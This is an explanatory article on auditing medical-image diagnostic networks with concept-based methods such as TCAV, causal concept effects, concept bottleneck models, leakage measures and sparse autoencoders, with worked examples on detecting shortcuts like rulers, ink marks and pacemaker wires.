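A stricter test compares the concept's score with the scores of random directions. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) describes a p-value for this, the share of random reference directions that score at least as high as the concept. For a concept that counts against a class, the auditor would instead count the directions that score at least as low. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space may still be too easy to beat, because even a meaningless CAV comes from real photographs and so tends to follow the directions in which their activations vary most. A fairer comparison would give each random concept its own fixed set of positives and average its scores over new negatives, as for the real concept.

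The false positive rate depends heavily on the choice of significance test. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) tested textures on classes that seemed unrelated to them, so a significant result would count as a false positive. The worst case was a texture concept tested on great white sharks. TCAV produced false positives there 100% of the time with a t-test, 80% with uniformly random directions and 60% with a permutation test. For RCAV, the paper's proposed alternative, the rates were 93%, 40% and 13%. Typical rates should be lower, and a network might actually use a texture that seems irrelevant to people. Still, because every TCAV result in this case was significant under the t-test, that test could not have helped an auditor tell a real concept from an irrelevant one.

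## Does a high score show that the diagnosis depends on the finding?

Even a perfectly repeatable TCAV score describes only how a logit responds to a tiny change in a layer's activations. A score of 0.9 for microaneurysms in grade 1 doesn't show that the network would have given a different grade without them, though readers will probably interpret it that way. The score also can't be inferred from a linear classifier's ability to detect microaneurysms in the layer.

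### Reading a finding, responding to it, depending on it

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, $m$ for the amount of microaneurysms in the photograph and $h$ for the amount of haemorrhage. Each row of the table describes a different imaginary network, and every photograph in the class has $m = 2$ and $h = 2$. A linear classifier could read $m$ from this layer perfectly in all four cases. (The vectors are not scaled to length 1, and a sensitivity of zero counts as "no".)

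| Logit | Vector for "microaneurysm" | Sensitivity | TCAV score | Change in the logit if the microaneurysms are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | None |
| $h$ | (1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1 | None |
| $0.1m + h$ | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | Falls by 0.2 |
| $\min(m, 1)$ | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | Falls by 1 |

In the top row, the network encodes microaneurysms, but its diagnosis doesn't depend on them. The next row uses the same network with a worse vector, made from examples in which microaneurysms usually appeared with haemorrhages. The score is now perfect, although the diagnosis still doesn't depend on microaneurysms. The same thing may have happened in the red-triangle experiment.

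The network in the third row does use microaneurysms, but removing them lowers the logit by only 0.2. If the other logits stay the same, the grade changes only in eyes where the second-highest logit was less than 0.2 below it.

A real network can also diagnose well when the findings are hard to recover from its layers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained an ordinary network to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, then fitted linear models to its layers to recover findings such as bone spurs. The recovered values had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' ratings, compared with 0.84 for networks trained to predict the findings. The ordinary network still graded the knees almost as well as those networks did. Koh and colleagues call accurate recovery necessary but not sufficient for explaining a network in terms of concepts. Even with an accurate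 linear model, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only one concept changes.

### Saturation

The last row of the table is an example of saturation, in which more of a finding has no further effect. If an image contains an amount $c$ of the finding and the logit is $\min(c, 1)$, then at $c = 2$ the derivative is

$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\min(2+\varepsilon,\,1) - \min(2,\,1)}{\varepsilon} = 0$$

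but removing the finding changes the logit by

$$\min(0,\,1) - \min(2,\,1) = -1$$

A network can easily compute this function, because $\min(c, 1) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - c)$.

The retinopathy scale saturates too. One haemorrhage is enough to move an eye from grade 1 to grade 2, and a tenth usually adds nothing. Suppose a class has ten eyes, three with $c = 0.5$ and seven with $c = 2$. The sensitivity is positive only for the three mild eyes, so the score is 0.3. An auditor would report that haemorrhages mostly count against the grade, even though removing them would lower the logit in all ten eyes.

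An auditor could find the problem by trying larger steps of several lengths. Moving from $c = 2$ to $c = 1$ doesn't change the logit, and moving from $c = 1$ to $c = 0$ lowers it by 1, so the auditor would see where the logit starts to fall. But a long step is even less likely than a short one to end at an activation that a photograph could produce.

### Steps that no photograph could cause

A layer that ends with a ReLU outputs no negative values. A CAV usually has both positive and negative components, so any step along it, however small, will push some of the zero values below zero and create an activation that no image could produce.

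The result can be badly wrong, because training constrains a network only on the activations that its training images produce. Suppose two numbers in a layer are always equal in real photographs, and the logit is

$$h(a) = a_1 + 100\,(a_1 - a_2)$$

For every real photograph, the second term is zero and the logit is $a_1$. Nothing in training would have removed the factor of 100, because it never affected a diagnosis. The gradient of the logit is (101, −100). When the finding becomes more pronounced in a real eye, both activations rise equally, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), and the sensitivity is about 0.71. A CAV of (0.8, 0.6) is only 8 degrees from this direction but gives a sensitivity of 20.8, while a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), 8 degrees away on the other side, gives −19.4.

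This example is extreme, but a CAV estimated from a hundred photographs in a space with thousands of dimensions is likely to be off by much more than 8 degrees. How much the error matters depends on how strongly the network responds to changes in directions along which real images don't vary, and a TCAV score doesn't measure that.

### The causal concept effect

The alternative is to change the image itself and run the whole network again. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

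$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

where $I$ is an image and $f(I)$ is the output, such as the probability of referable retinopathy. The notation $do(C=1)$ means that someone puts the concept into the image and leaves everything else alone. This is different from selecting images that happen to contain it. Suppose the average output is 0.9 for eyes with haemorrhages and 0.2 for eyes without. The difference of 0.7 also includes the effects of exudates and everything else that comes with haemorrhages. If editing the haemorrhages out of the first group lowers its average to 0.6, their own effect in those eyes is 0.3.

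The definition requires pairs of images that differ only in the concept. Goyal and colleagues note that this may be impossible when concepts exclude each other. For example, removing "irregular streaks" from a mole also changes another concept if the streaks must become regular or disappear.

"Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)", co-written by Been Kim, the lead author of the original TCAV paper, contains some of the clearest evidence that a high TCAV score doesn't show dependence. In one experiment, a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and its predictions stayed the same when the researchers recoloured the bars. Colour therefore had a causal effect of 0, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

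The table gives results from more versions of this experiment and from another experiment, in which the researchers pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. In both experiments, they could compute the true effect by making the change themselves.

| Task | Share with the concept in each class | True causal effect | Effect estimated with generated images | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
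| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom or shower | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom or shower | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Bathroom or shower | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The last two columns have different scales, since an irrelevant concept should have a causal effect of 0 but a TCAV score near 0.5. Even so, a TCAV score of 0.76 for a colour that made no difference is misleading, and the TCAV scores for effects of 0.39 and 0.58 are nearly the same.

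Goyal and colleagues attribute the score of 1.0 to the correlation between the concept and the class, and describe TCAV as relying purely on correlations. That description is slightly overstated, because the gradient comes from the network's own computation and only the vector comes from examples. The score would also be 1.0, even with a perfect vector, if every image had a tiny positive sensitivity to colour, too small to affect the prediction. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, an auditor would be wrong to report that the network relies on colour.

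Outside such controlled settings, the researchers estimate the effect with a variational autoencoder, which can generate new images. They give it the class and the concept as extra inputs, so they can change the concept while keeping everything else the same. Generating both images of each pair from scratch gave the good estimates in the table. Editing an existing image, which an auditor would need to do to study particular patients, was less accurate for the bars. It gave 0.30 where the true effect was 0.58, and 0.04 where it was 0.39.

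### Editing a patient's image

None of those experiments used medical images, which are harder to edit. In the chest X-ray counterfactuals described earlier, the edits for atelectasis barely overlapped the affected region. If a diagnostic network gave the same answer before and after such an edit, that would not show whether it depends on atelectasis.

An edit can also change features it was meant to leave alone. Min, You and colleagues (2026) report in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* that existing methods for chest X-rays alter demographic attributes when only the disease should change. If an edit that shrinks an enlarged heart also makes the patient look younger, the network may be responding to the apparent age. Their model restricts each edit to a specific region, which should help limit these unintended changes.

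The word "counterfactual" can be confusing here. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), a counterfactual explanation can in principle be any image that changes the classification, though a good one stays close to the original. Such an image always changes the diagnosis because the software selects it for doing so. To measure dependence on haemorrhages, the auditor needs an image selected because the haemorrhages are gone, whether or not the grade changes.

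Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on the generated images, which an auditor could adapt:

- Change the class itself, which should have a large effect. On coloured digits, changing the digit had an average effect of 0.152, where the maximum was about 0.2.
- Change a random label that has nothing to do with the image, which should have no effect. On the digits, this gave 0.003.

Passing both doesn't prove that the estimates are right, but failing either one suggests that they are badly wrong.

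For retinopathy, the pasted images that Corbetta and colleagues make would allow a rough version of the experiment without a generative model. Suppose pasting haemorrhages into healthy eyes raises the average probability of referral by 0.30, and pasting healthy tissue into the same places raises it by 0.05. The cut edges then account for about 0.05 of the increase, and the haemorrhages for the other 0.25. This would measure the effect of adding haemorrhages to an eye with no other findings. Removing haemorrhages from an eye that also has exudates could have a much smaller effect.

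### How much of the performance do the concepts account for?

TCAV and the causal concept effect both test one finding at a time. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to understand the predictions. They propose a completeness score for a whole set of concepts.

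To compute it, they reduce each activation to its concept scores, which measure how far the activation points along each concept vector (values below a threshold become zero). A small network then tries to reconstruct a useful activation from these few numbers, and the rest of the original network makes its prediction from the reconstruction. If $A_C$ is the best accuracy achievable this way, $A_f$ the accuracy of the original network and $A_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness is

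$$\eta = \frac{A_C - A_r}{A_f - A_r}$$

For example, if a network is right in 80% of cases, guessing is right in 20%, and predictions from the concept scores alone are right in 65%, the completeness is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the XOR function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. Knowing only one concept doesn't help predict the output, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues also note that TCAV might miss such concepts. If the function is written as $a + b - 2ab$, its derivative with respect to $a$ is $1 - 2b$, which is 1 when $b$ is absent and −1 when it is present. If half the images in the class show only $a$ and half show only $b$, the TCAV score for $a$ is 0.5, the same as for an irrelevant concept, even though removing $a$ from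 an image that shows only $a$ changes the output.

Class imbalance can distort the completeness score in a medical dataset. On the photographs that Storås and Sundgaard used, a reconstruction that ignored the concepts and always led to "grade 0" would be right about 68% of the time, compared with 81.2% for their ordinary network. If the baseline is 20%, the accuracy of random guessing among five grades, the completeness score would be (68 − 20) / (81.2 − 20), or about 0.78, for concepts that carry no information. Balanced accuracy would reduce this score to 0. An auditor should also compute the completeness of the same number of random vectors, since these can carry a good deal of information.

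High completeness doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on a finding either. If haemorrhages and microaneurysms always appeared together, the haemorrhage scores could account for the grades of a network that used only microaneurysms. Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness among the concepts with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each concept adds over every possible order of adding them. If completeness is 0.6 with either finding alone and with both together, each finding gets 0.3, regardless of which one the network uses.

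### Building the dependence in

Some researchers conclude that it is better to build a network that has to compute its output from the concepts. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* that explanations made after training may not reflect how the network reaches its decisions, and that this is especially problematic in medicine.

In Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model, the first part, $g$, predicts the concepts and the second, $f$, receives only those predictions, so the output is $f(g(x))$. They compare three ways of training it. An independent bottleneck trains $f$ on the true concepts, while a sequential one trains $g$ first and then trains $f$ on its predictions. A joint bottleneck trains both at once by minimising

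$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes accurate concepts more important relative to an accurate diagnosis.

Their medical test used 36,369 knee X-rays, graded for arthritis from 0 to 3 after they merged the two lowest grades of the usual scale. The concepts were ten findings that radiologists had rated, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. The table gives root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake. For the ordinary network, the error on the findings is that of linear models fitted to its layers.

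| Network | Error in the grade | Average error in the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The bottleneck models graded the knees at least as well as the ordinary network, and the sequential one matched it with only about a quarter of the data.

When the researchers corrected just two predicted findings to match the radiologists' ratings, the error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so each correction gives the network some of the information behind the correct grade.

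These corrections test dependence directly, without a vector or gradient. But as Koh and colleagues make clear, they test dependence on the network's *prediction* of a bone spur, not on the bone spur in the X-ray. If $g$ predicted bone spurs from the width of the joint space, correcting the prediction would still change the grade, and a radiologist would still think the explanation was about bone spurs. To find out whether $g$ uses the bone spur itself, an auditor would have to edit the X-ray, which bottlenecks were supposed to avoid.

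Bottlenecks can also reduce accuracy, as in the retinal models of Storås and Sundgaard. In *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025) report 93.61% accuracy on a collection of skin images for a bottleneck that got its concepts without human labels, compared with 99.13% for a standard network. They also found that slight noise in an image could change which concepts came out as most important. To recover the accuracy, they let the final step use ordinary image features alongside the concepts, so the diagnosis no longer has to depend on the concepts.

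### Leakage

Even without such a bypass, a concept prediction can contain information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a bottleneck gives "haemorrhage" a value of 0.90 in grade 2 eyes and 0.95 in grade 3 eyes. A doctor would read both values as "yes", but the second part of the network can separate the grades with a threshold at 0.93. If a doctor confirms the haemorrhage in a grade 2 eye by setting the value to 1, the network will classify the eye as grade 3.

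Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form, task leakage, as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable tells about another. The predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ tells more about the diagnosis $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. In the other form, inter-concept leakage, it tells more about another concept than the true concept does.

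How the network is trained affects leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which joint training caused significant leakage even when the concepts were uncorrelated. Koh and colleagues' joint model may be an example. With $\lambda$ at only 0.01, replacing its predicted findings with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

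*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. If perfect knowledge of the findings allows at most 70% accuracy and the model reaches 78%, at least 8 points must come from something else. A surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a model that predicts the findings poorly could leak a lot and still stay below 70%.

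*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studied leakage in a concept bottleneck model that used patient records instead of images. The model had to identify ARDS, a severe form of lung failure, in 1,953 intensive-care patients. The researchers worried that concepts taken from measurements, such as low blood oxygen, can leak because they are closely tied to the diagnosis. They therefore had a language model extract further concepts, such as pneumonia or cardiac arrest, from the clinical notes, and they report that performance improved by 8–10%. They argue that this also reduces leakage, since doctors wrote the notes independently of the labelling.

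That argument is doubtful. The clinician labelled the patients by reading the notes, the radiology reports and the heart scans. One of the added concepts is the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, which is almost the label itself. Adding such a concept should improve performance whether or not leakage fell.

### Is leakage always bad?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because the list of concepts is nearly always incomplete. If the diagnosis depends on something nobody labelled, a bottleneck without leakage can't use it. On this view, leakage is "benign" if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and stays separate from the part a user changes when correcting a concept.

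The evidence comes from bird photographs labelled with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck with very little leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The first model stayed responsive to corrections because its training also penalised wrong answers given after all the concepts had been corrected.

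Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, close to the 4.5 shared by two low-leakage bottlenecks with different random seeds. Without the extra penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

This is a good reason not to reject every model that leaks. It is weaker evidence that the model relies mainly on the named concepts, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the gain of almost 26 points suggests that the unlabelled numbers matter a great deal. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partially explain such a model, and that it is legitimate to worry that leakage helps networks learn shortcuts, but does not consider this worry specific to concept-based models. A partial explanation may be acceptable for a bird guide, but if a hospital's model relied on a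 shortcut such as a chest drain, the unlabelled numbers would be where it was encoded.

### Corrections that do less harm and less good

Corrections can fail to help, and developers have started to train networks so that corrections do less harm. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, tested what this achieves on breast ultrasound images from three sources. The concepts were six descriptors that radiologists use, such as the margin and orientation of a lump. For each correction, the researchers measured the change in the loss, a number that is larger the less probability the network gives to the right diagnosis. They averaged the increases as harm and the decreases as gain, so that

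$$\text{loss after correction} = \text{loss before} + \text{harm} - \text{gain}$$

They compared networks trained to do well on average over the possible corrections with networks trained for the worst case. To isolate the response to corrections, they gave both the same starting predictions. Worst-case training reduced the harm, but it reduced the gain by more, and the loss after correction was higher in all 21 comparisons. For networks trained on a private image collection, the loss was higher by 0.009 on that collection and by 0.140 and 0.082 on the two public ones.

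The comparison doesn't measure leakage or show that the worst-case networks are worse overall, since their uncorrected predictions were slightly more accurate on all three sources. It does matter to anyone who uses corrections to test dependence. A network that ignored its concepts completely would have a harm of exactly zero, so the harm has to be reported together with the gain.

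## Can concept testing expose shortcuts in a diagnostic network?

Concept vectors often represent artifacts better than clinical findings. In the melanoma re-analysis by Nicolson and colleagues, classifiers recognised rulers and dark image corners much more reliably than the features dermatologists look for. An auditor can also paste a ruler into a photograph and see whether the diagnosis changes, which is much harder to do with an irregular streak. But TCAV only tests the concepts an auditor thinks of, so it misses the many shortcuts nobody would think to look for.

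### Rulers, plasters and ink

Skin photographs often show rulers, plasters and pen marks. Dermatologists use blue or purple ink to mark lesions for biopsy, so ink gives a network evidence that a doctor was already suspicious. A ruler may do the same. A plaster could be associated with a benign or a malignant diagnosis, depending on the habits of the clinics that supplied the images.

To test whether the network uses rulers as a shortcut, the auditor collects one set of photographs with rulers and one without, keeping the same mix of diagnoses, cameras and skin types in both. The auditor then computes a pattern CAV and the TCAV scores for every class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that the choice of class matters. A shortcut that predicts melanoma, for example, can only be confirmed on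 the melanoma output.

They also define a "spurious score" that an auditor can use to check the result on whole images. It covers images that don't contain the artifact and that the network doesn't assign to class $j$, the class the artifact goes with:

$$\mathrm{SC}_j = P(\text{network predicts } j \text{ after someone adds the artifact})$$

Suppose a network classifies 200 ruler-free photographs as harmless, but 30 of them as "melanoma" once an auditor pastes in a ruler. The spurious score is 30/200, or 0.15. As a control, the auditor pastes in plain skin of the same size. Adebayo and colleagues treated a score above 0.85 as proof of reliance and a score below 0.1 as showing no reliance. Real networks may well score in between, in which case someone has to decide how much reliance is acceptable.

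### A reassuring score can be wrong

In the timestamp experiment in *Navigating Neural Space*, a network with a severe shortcut had a TCAV score fairly close to neutral. Adding the timestamp to every test image lowered VGG16's accuracy from 82% to 28%, but its TCAV score for the timestamp was only 0.14 away from the neutral 0.5. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell less, from 87% to 55%, yet its score was 0.39 away from 0.5.

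The network that the timestamp harmed more therefore looked less suspicious. The researchers used the timestamp's true direction, measured on each image, so a badly estimated vector can't be the reason. They tested the two networks at different depths, which may account for part of the gap. Saturation is another possible reason. The researchers computed TCAV scores on images that already contained the concept, and if one timestamp is enough to decide the diagnosis, adding slightly more of it may barely change the network's output.

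A shortcut can be inactive in images without the artifact. Suppose $r$ is the amount of ruler in a photograph and the melanoma logit contains the term $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5)$. At $r = 0$, a tiny increase in $r$ doesn't change the logit, so the sensitivity is zero. A complete ruler ($r = 1$) raises the logit by 0.5. If 5% of the melanoma photographs show a complete ruler and the others show none, the TCAV score is 0.05, and a reader would conclude that rulers count against melanoma.

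An auditor can catch some of these errors by scoring images with and without the artifact separately, but pasting the artifact into images is the more direct test. Pasting covers only the artifacts the auditor tries, and a network unaffected by white rulers may still respond to black ones.

### The shortcut nobody suspected

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished knee arthritis network that relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

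They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, they added a hospital tag or stripes to the training images of one class, or blurred those images' backgrounds. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty. They compared these networks with ones that ignored all three signals.

For the hand X-rays, the clinical concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the ulna. A radiologist labelled the examples, and the researchers trained 100 linear models per concept.

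TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when tested on them directly, but it had trouble with the blur. The scores for the clinical concepts did not differ significantly between the shortcut networks and the sound networks for any of the planted signals, so an auditor who tested only the six regions of the hand would have had no warning of the shortcut.

The significance test is weak evidence that the scores were really alike. It was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between two cumulative curves. With six scores per network, for instance, the gap would have to reach 5/6 to be significant at 0.05. But there is also a simple reason to expect similar scores. Suppose $c$ is a clinical feature, $t$ is the tag, and two networks compute

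$$h_{\text{sound}} = c, \qquad h_{\text{shortcut}} = 0.5\,c + 5\,t$$

The second network depends mostly on the tag, and its sensitivity to the clinical feature $c$ is 0.5, compared with 1 for the first network. Both sensitivities are positive for every image, so both networks get a TCAV score of 1. Normal-looking clinical scores therefore can't rule out a shortcut.

TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared basic gradient maps for tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the one that ignored it. The TCAV scores did not suggest that the sound networks relied on the planted signals.

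### What people did with the explanations

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed network. They told some participants that the network might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Not warned, sound network | Not warned, shortcut network | Warned, sound network | Warned, shortcut network |
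|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the participants who had been warned and saw TCAV scores tended to reject the shortcut network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know about the signal.

The median ratings are slightly more encouraging. Even without a warning, TCAV users rated the shortcut network one point lower than the sound one, the same difference as among users who were warned. But a rating of 3 is neutral and might not stop a hospital from buying the network. The study also used pictures of dogs, so it doesn't show how well a radiologist would notice a problem in scores for clinical concepts.

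*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, but an auditor seldom has both networks.

### Letting an algorithm propose the concepts

Researchers can use software to find candidate concepts instead of relying on someone to guess the shortcut. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts the images of a class into segments and runs each segment through the network. It groups segments with similar activations, treats each group as a concept, and computes a TCAV score for each one. A person then looks at each group and decides what its segments have in common.

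ACE could find a hospital tag this way, because a tag can form a separate segment. According to Adebayo and colleagues, ACE would miss a blurred background, since blur isn't an object it can cut out. It would miss scanner type for the same reason, which they mention as a shortcut in a hip-fracture network. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) add that filling in the area around a segment creates artificial edges, which contaminate the segment's activation.

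*ConEx* avoids some of these problems but introduces one that matters for audits. It starts with a list of phrases that describe a class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation model to find them in the images. It keeps only the concepts that occur often enough and cover enough of the object. These rules make sense for explaining what a bird looks like, but they could discard the concepts an auditor is looking for, because a ruler lies next to the lesion rather than on it and a timestamp might appear on only 1% of the images. Elisha and colleagues present the focus on meaningful features as a way to keep background artifacts out of explanations, but an explanation that omits those artifacts is misleading if the network uses them.

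*ConEx* was tested on everyday photographs. Corbetta and colleagues think automatic concept extraction has so far been of limited use in medical imaging because the relevant features are subtle and specific to the field.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches the activations themselves, so it doesn't depend on segments. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_j$ and describes each activation $a$ as a mixture of a few of them. A common version minimises

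$$\Big\lVert a - \sum_j z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $z_j$ is the amount of direction $j$ in the image. The left-hand term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the penalty keeps most of the amounts at zero. Each direction is then a candidate concept, and the auditor can compute a class's sensitivity to it just as with a CAV, without any probe set.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The learned features reconstructed the original activations with an $R^2$ of up to 0.941, and just ten of them recovered up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks.

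A percentage like this can overstate how much performance remains. If performance were measured by AUC, a network that fell from 0.80 to 0.70 would keep 87.5% of its score but only two thirds of its improvement over guessing (0.50). The remaining features could also include a shortcut that affects a small group of patients.

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. By their measures, the autoencoders' features were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's own. However, an interpretable feature may have no effect on the diagnosis, so finding one labeled "pacemaker" doesn't mean that the network uses pacemakers as a shortcut.

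Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a sparse autoencoder to identify spurious concepts in the CheXpert X-rays, then trained the network not to rely on them. On data where a shortcut accompanied the diagnosis, they report ceiling accuracy even for the group of patients on whom the network did worst. The result is promising, but they could measure it only because they knew which patients had the shortcut, and an auditor searching for an unknown shortcut can't group patients this way.

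### Testing 20,000 words

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a list that can include the 20,000 most common English words as well as medical terms. They compare their method to genetic studies that scan the whole genome without a hypothesis.

The models they test accept images and text, and answer in text. A separate vision-language model, OpenCLIP, rates how well each word fits each image, so nobody has to label anything. Let $A$ contain the tested model's activations, one row per image, and let $y_k$ contain the ratings for word $k$. The concept vector comes from a regression with a penalty on large weights:

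$$\hat w_k = \arg\min_w \lVert A w - y_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Scaled to length 1, it becomes $v_k$. The importance of the word is the average sensitivity over all $N$ images,

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i) \cdot v_k$$

where $S$ is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant". This is much like a regression concept vector with automatic ratings, except that it uses the mean sensitivity and not a count of signs.

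A longer list of words adds little computing time, because the sum is the same as the average gradient multiplied by $v_k$. The software computes that gradient once and reuses it for every word. Going from 500 words to 20,000 added only 8 seconds to a run of 60 to 90 seconds. However, opposite effects cancel in the average. If ink raised the output for half the patients and lowered it equally for the other half, its importance would be zero. An auditor therefore has to run the method separately for each group of patients, as Janizek and colleagues did for lighter and darker skin.

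### How well the ranking works

Janizek and colleagues first used simple drawings to train models that relied on known features to different degrees. They compared each feature's importance with its real effect on the output. The correlation was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The other two pairs, left versus right and top versus bottom, showed no significant positive correlation, so the method would be a poor test of whether a network relies on a marker's position.

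The next experiment used a feature that counted against an answer in training but appeared with that answer in the audit images. This could easily happen if an auditor tested a network on X-rays from another hospital. The gradient-based method got the direction of the effect right 92% of the time. A simpler method that only correlates the words with the model's answers was right 18% of the time, because it mostly picked up the pattern in the new images. This is good evidence for using gradients, at least on simple drawings.

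The significance test is less reliable. The researchers repeat the analysis on resampled images and divide the significance threshold by the number of words. But the repeats reuse the same images, so they aren't independent. In the chest X-ray experiment, with 25 repeats and about 10,000 words, a mean only 1.2 standard deviations from zero would pass. With more repeats, even smaller effects would pass, as with the original TCAV test. The ranking is therefore more useful for deciding what to check than as a list of discoveries.

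### Ink, faces and wires

The main medical test used photographs of skin lesions and OpenFlamingo, a family of open models that aren't specialised in medicine. The researchers wanted to know why adding worked examples to the prompt made one of these models better at recognising cancer on darker skin but worse on lighter skin.

The words "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small areas of bleeding in the skin) were among those that raised the probability of "malignant". The images that best matched these words showed blue and purple ink. One or both words were significant for darker skin whether or not the prompt contained worked examples, but for lighter skin only when it contained none.

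To check this, the researchers generated close-ups of healthy skin and added four purple dots to each. The dots affected the output in the same three situations and not in the fourth. The prediction was specific and could have been wrong, so this result is much better evidence than the ranking alone. The result also means that one test for ink isn't enough, because whether the same model uses the shortcut can depend on the patient's skin and the wording of the prompt.

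In another OpenFlamingo model, words such as "neck" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant". Generated images of faces and scalps also lowered it, compared with images of plain skin. Janizek and colleagues write that lesions on a face or scalp got lower predictions than identical lesions on plain skin, but according to their own appendix, the images contained no lesions. The experiment shows that the background affects the prediction, but not how large the effect would be for a real melanoma on the scalp. This may not be a pure shortcut, because some skin diseases are more common on certain parts of the body, so body site can be legitimate evidence.

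For chest X-rays, one of the top words for "abnormal" was "wiring". The matching images showed pacemaker wires, heart monitor leads and other devices, much like the chest drains in the pneumothorax networks. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut, but they don't report testing this by adding wires to X-rays or removing them. Patients with devices also tend to have other abnormalities, so the vector may represent some of those.

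### Who names a discovered concept?

The model was responding to a doctor's pen marks, but an auditor who trusted the label "purpura/petechiae" would have reported that it detects bleeding in the skin, a real medical sign. Janizek and colleagues noticed the error by looking at the images that matched the label most and least. They describe their method as a way to generate hypotheses that people must interpret and test. Even on their simple drawings, the method gave unexpected names, such as "loops" for hollow shapes and "cube" for solid rectangles.

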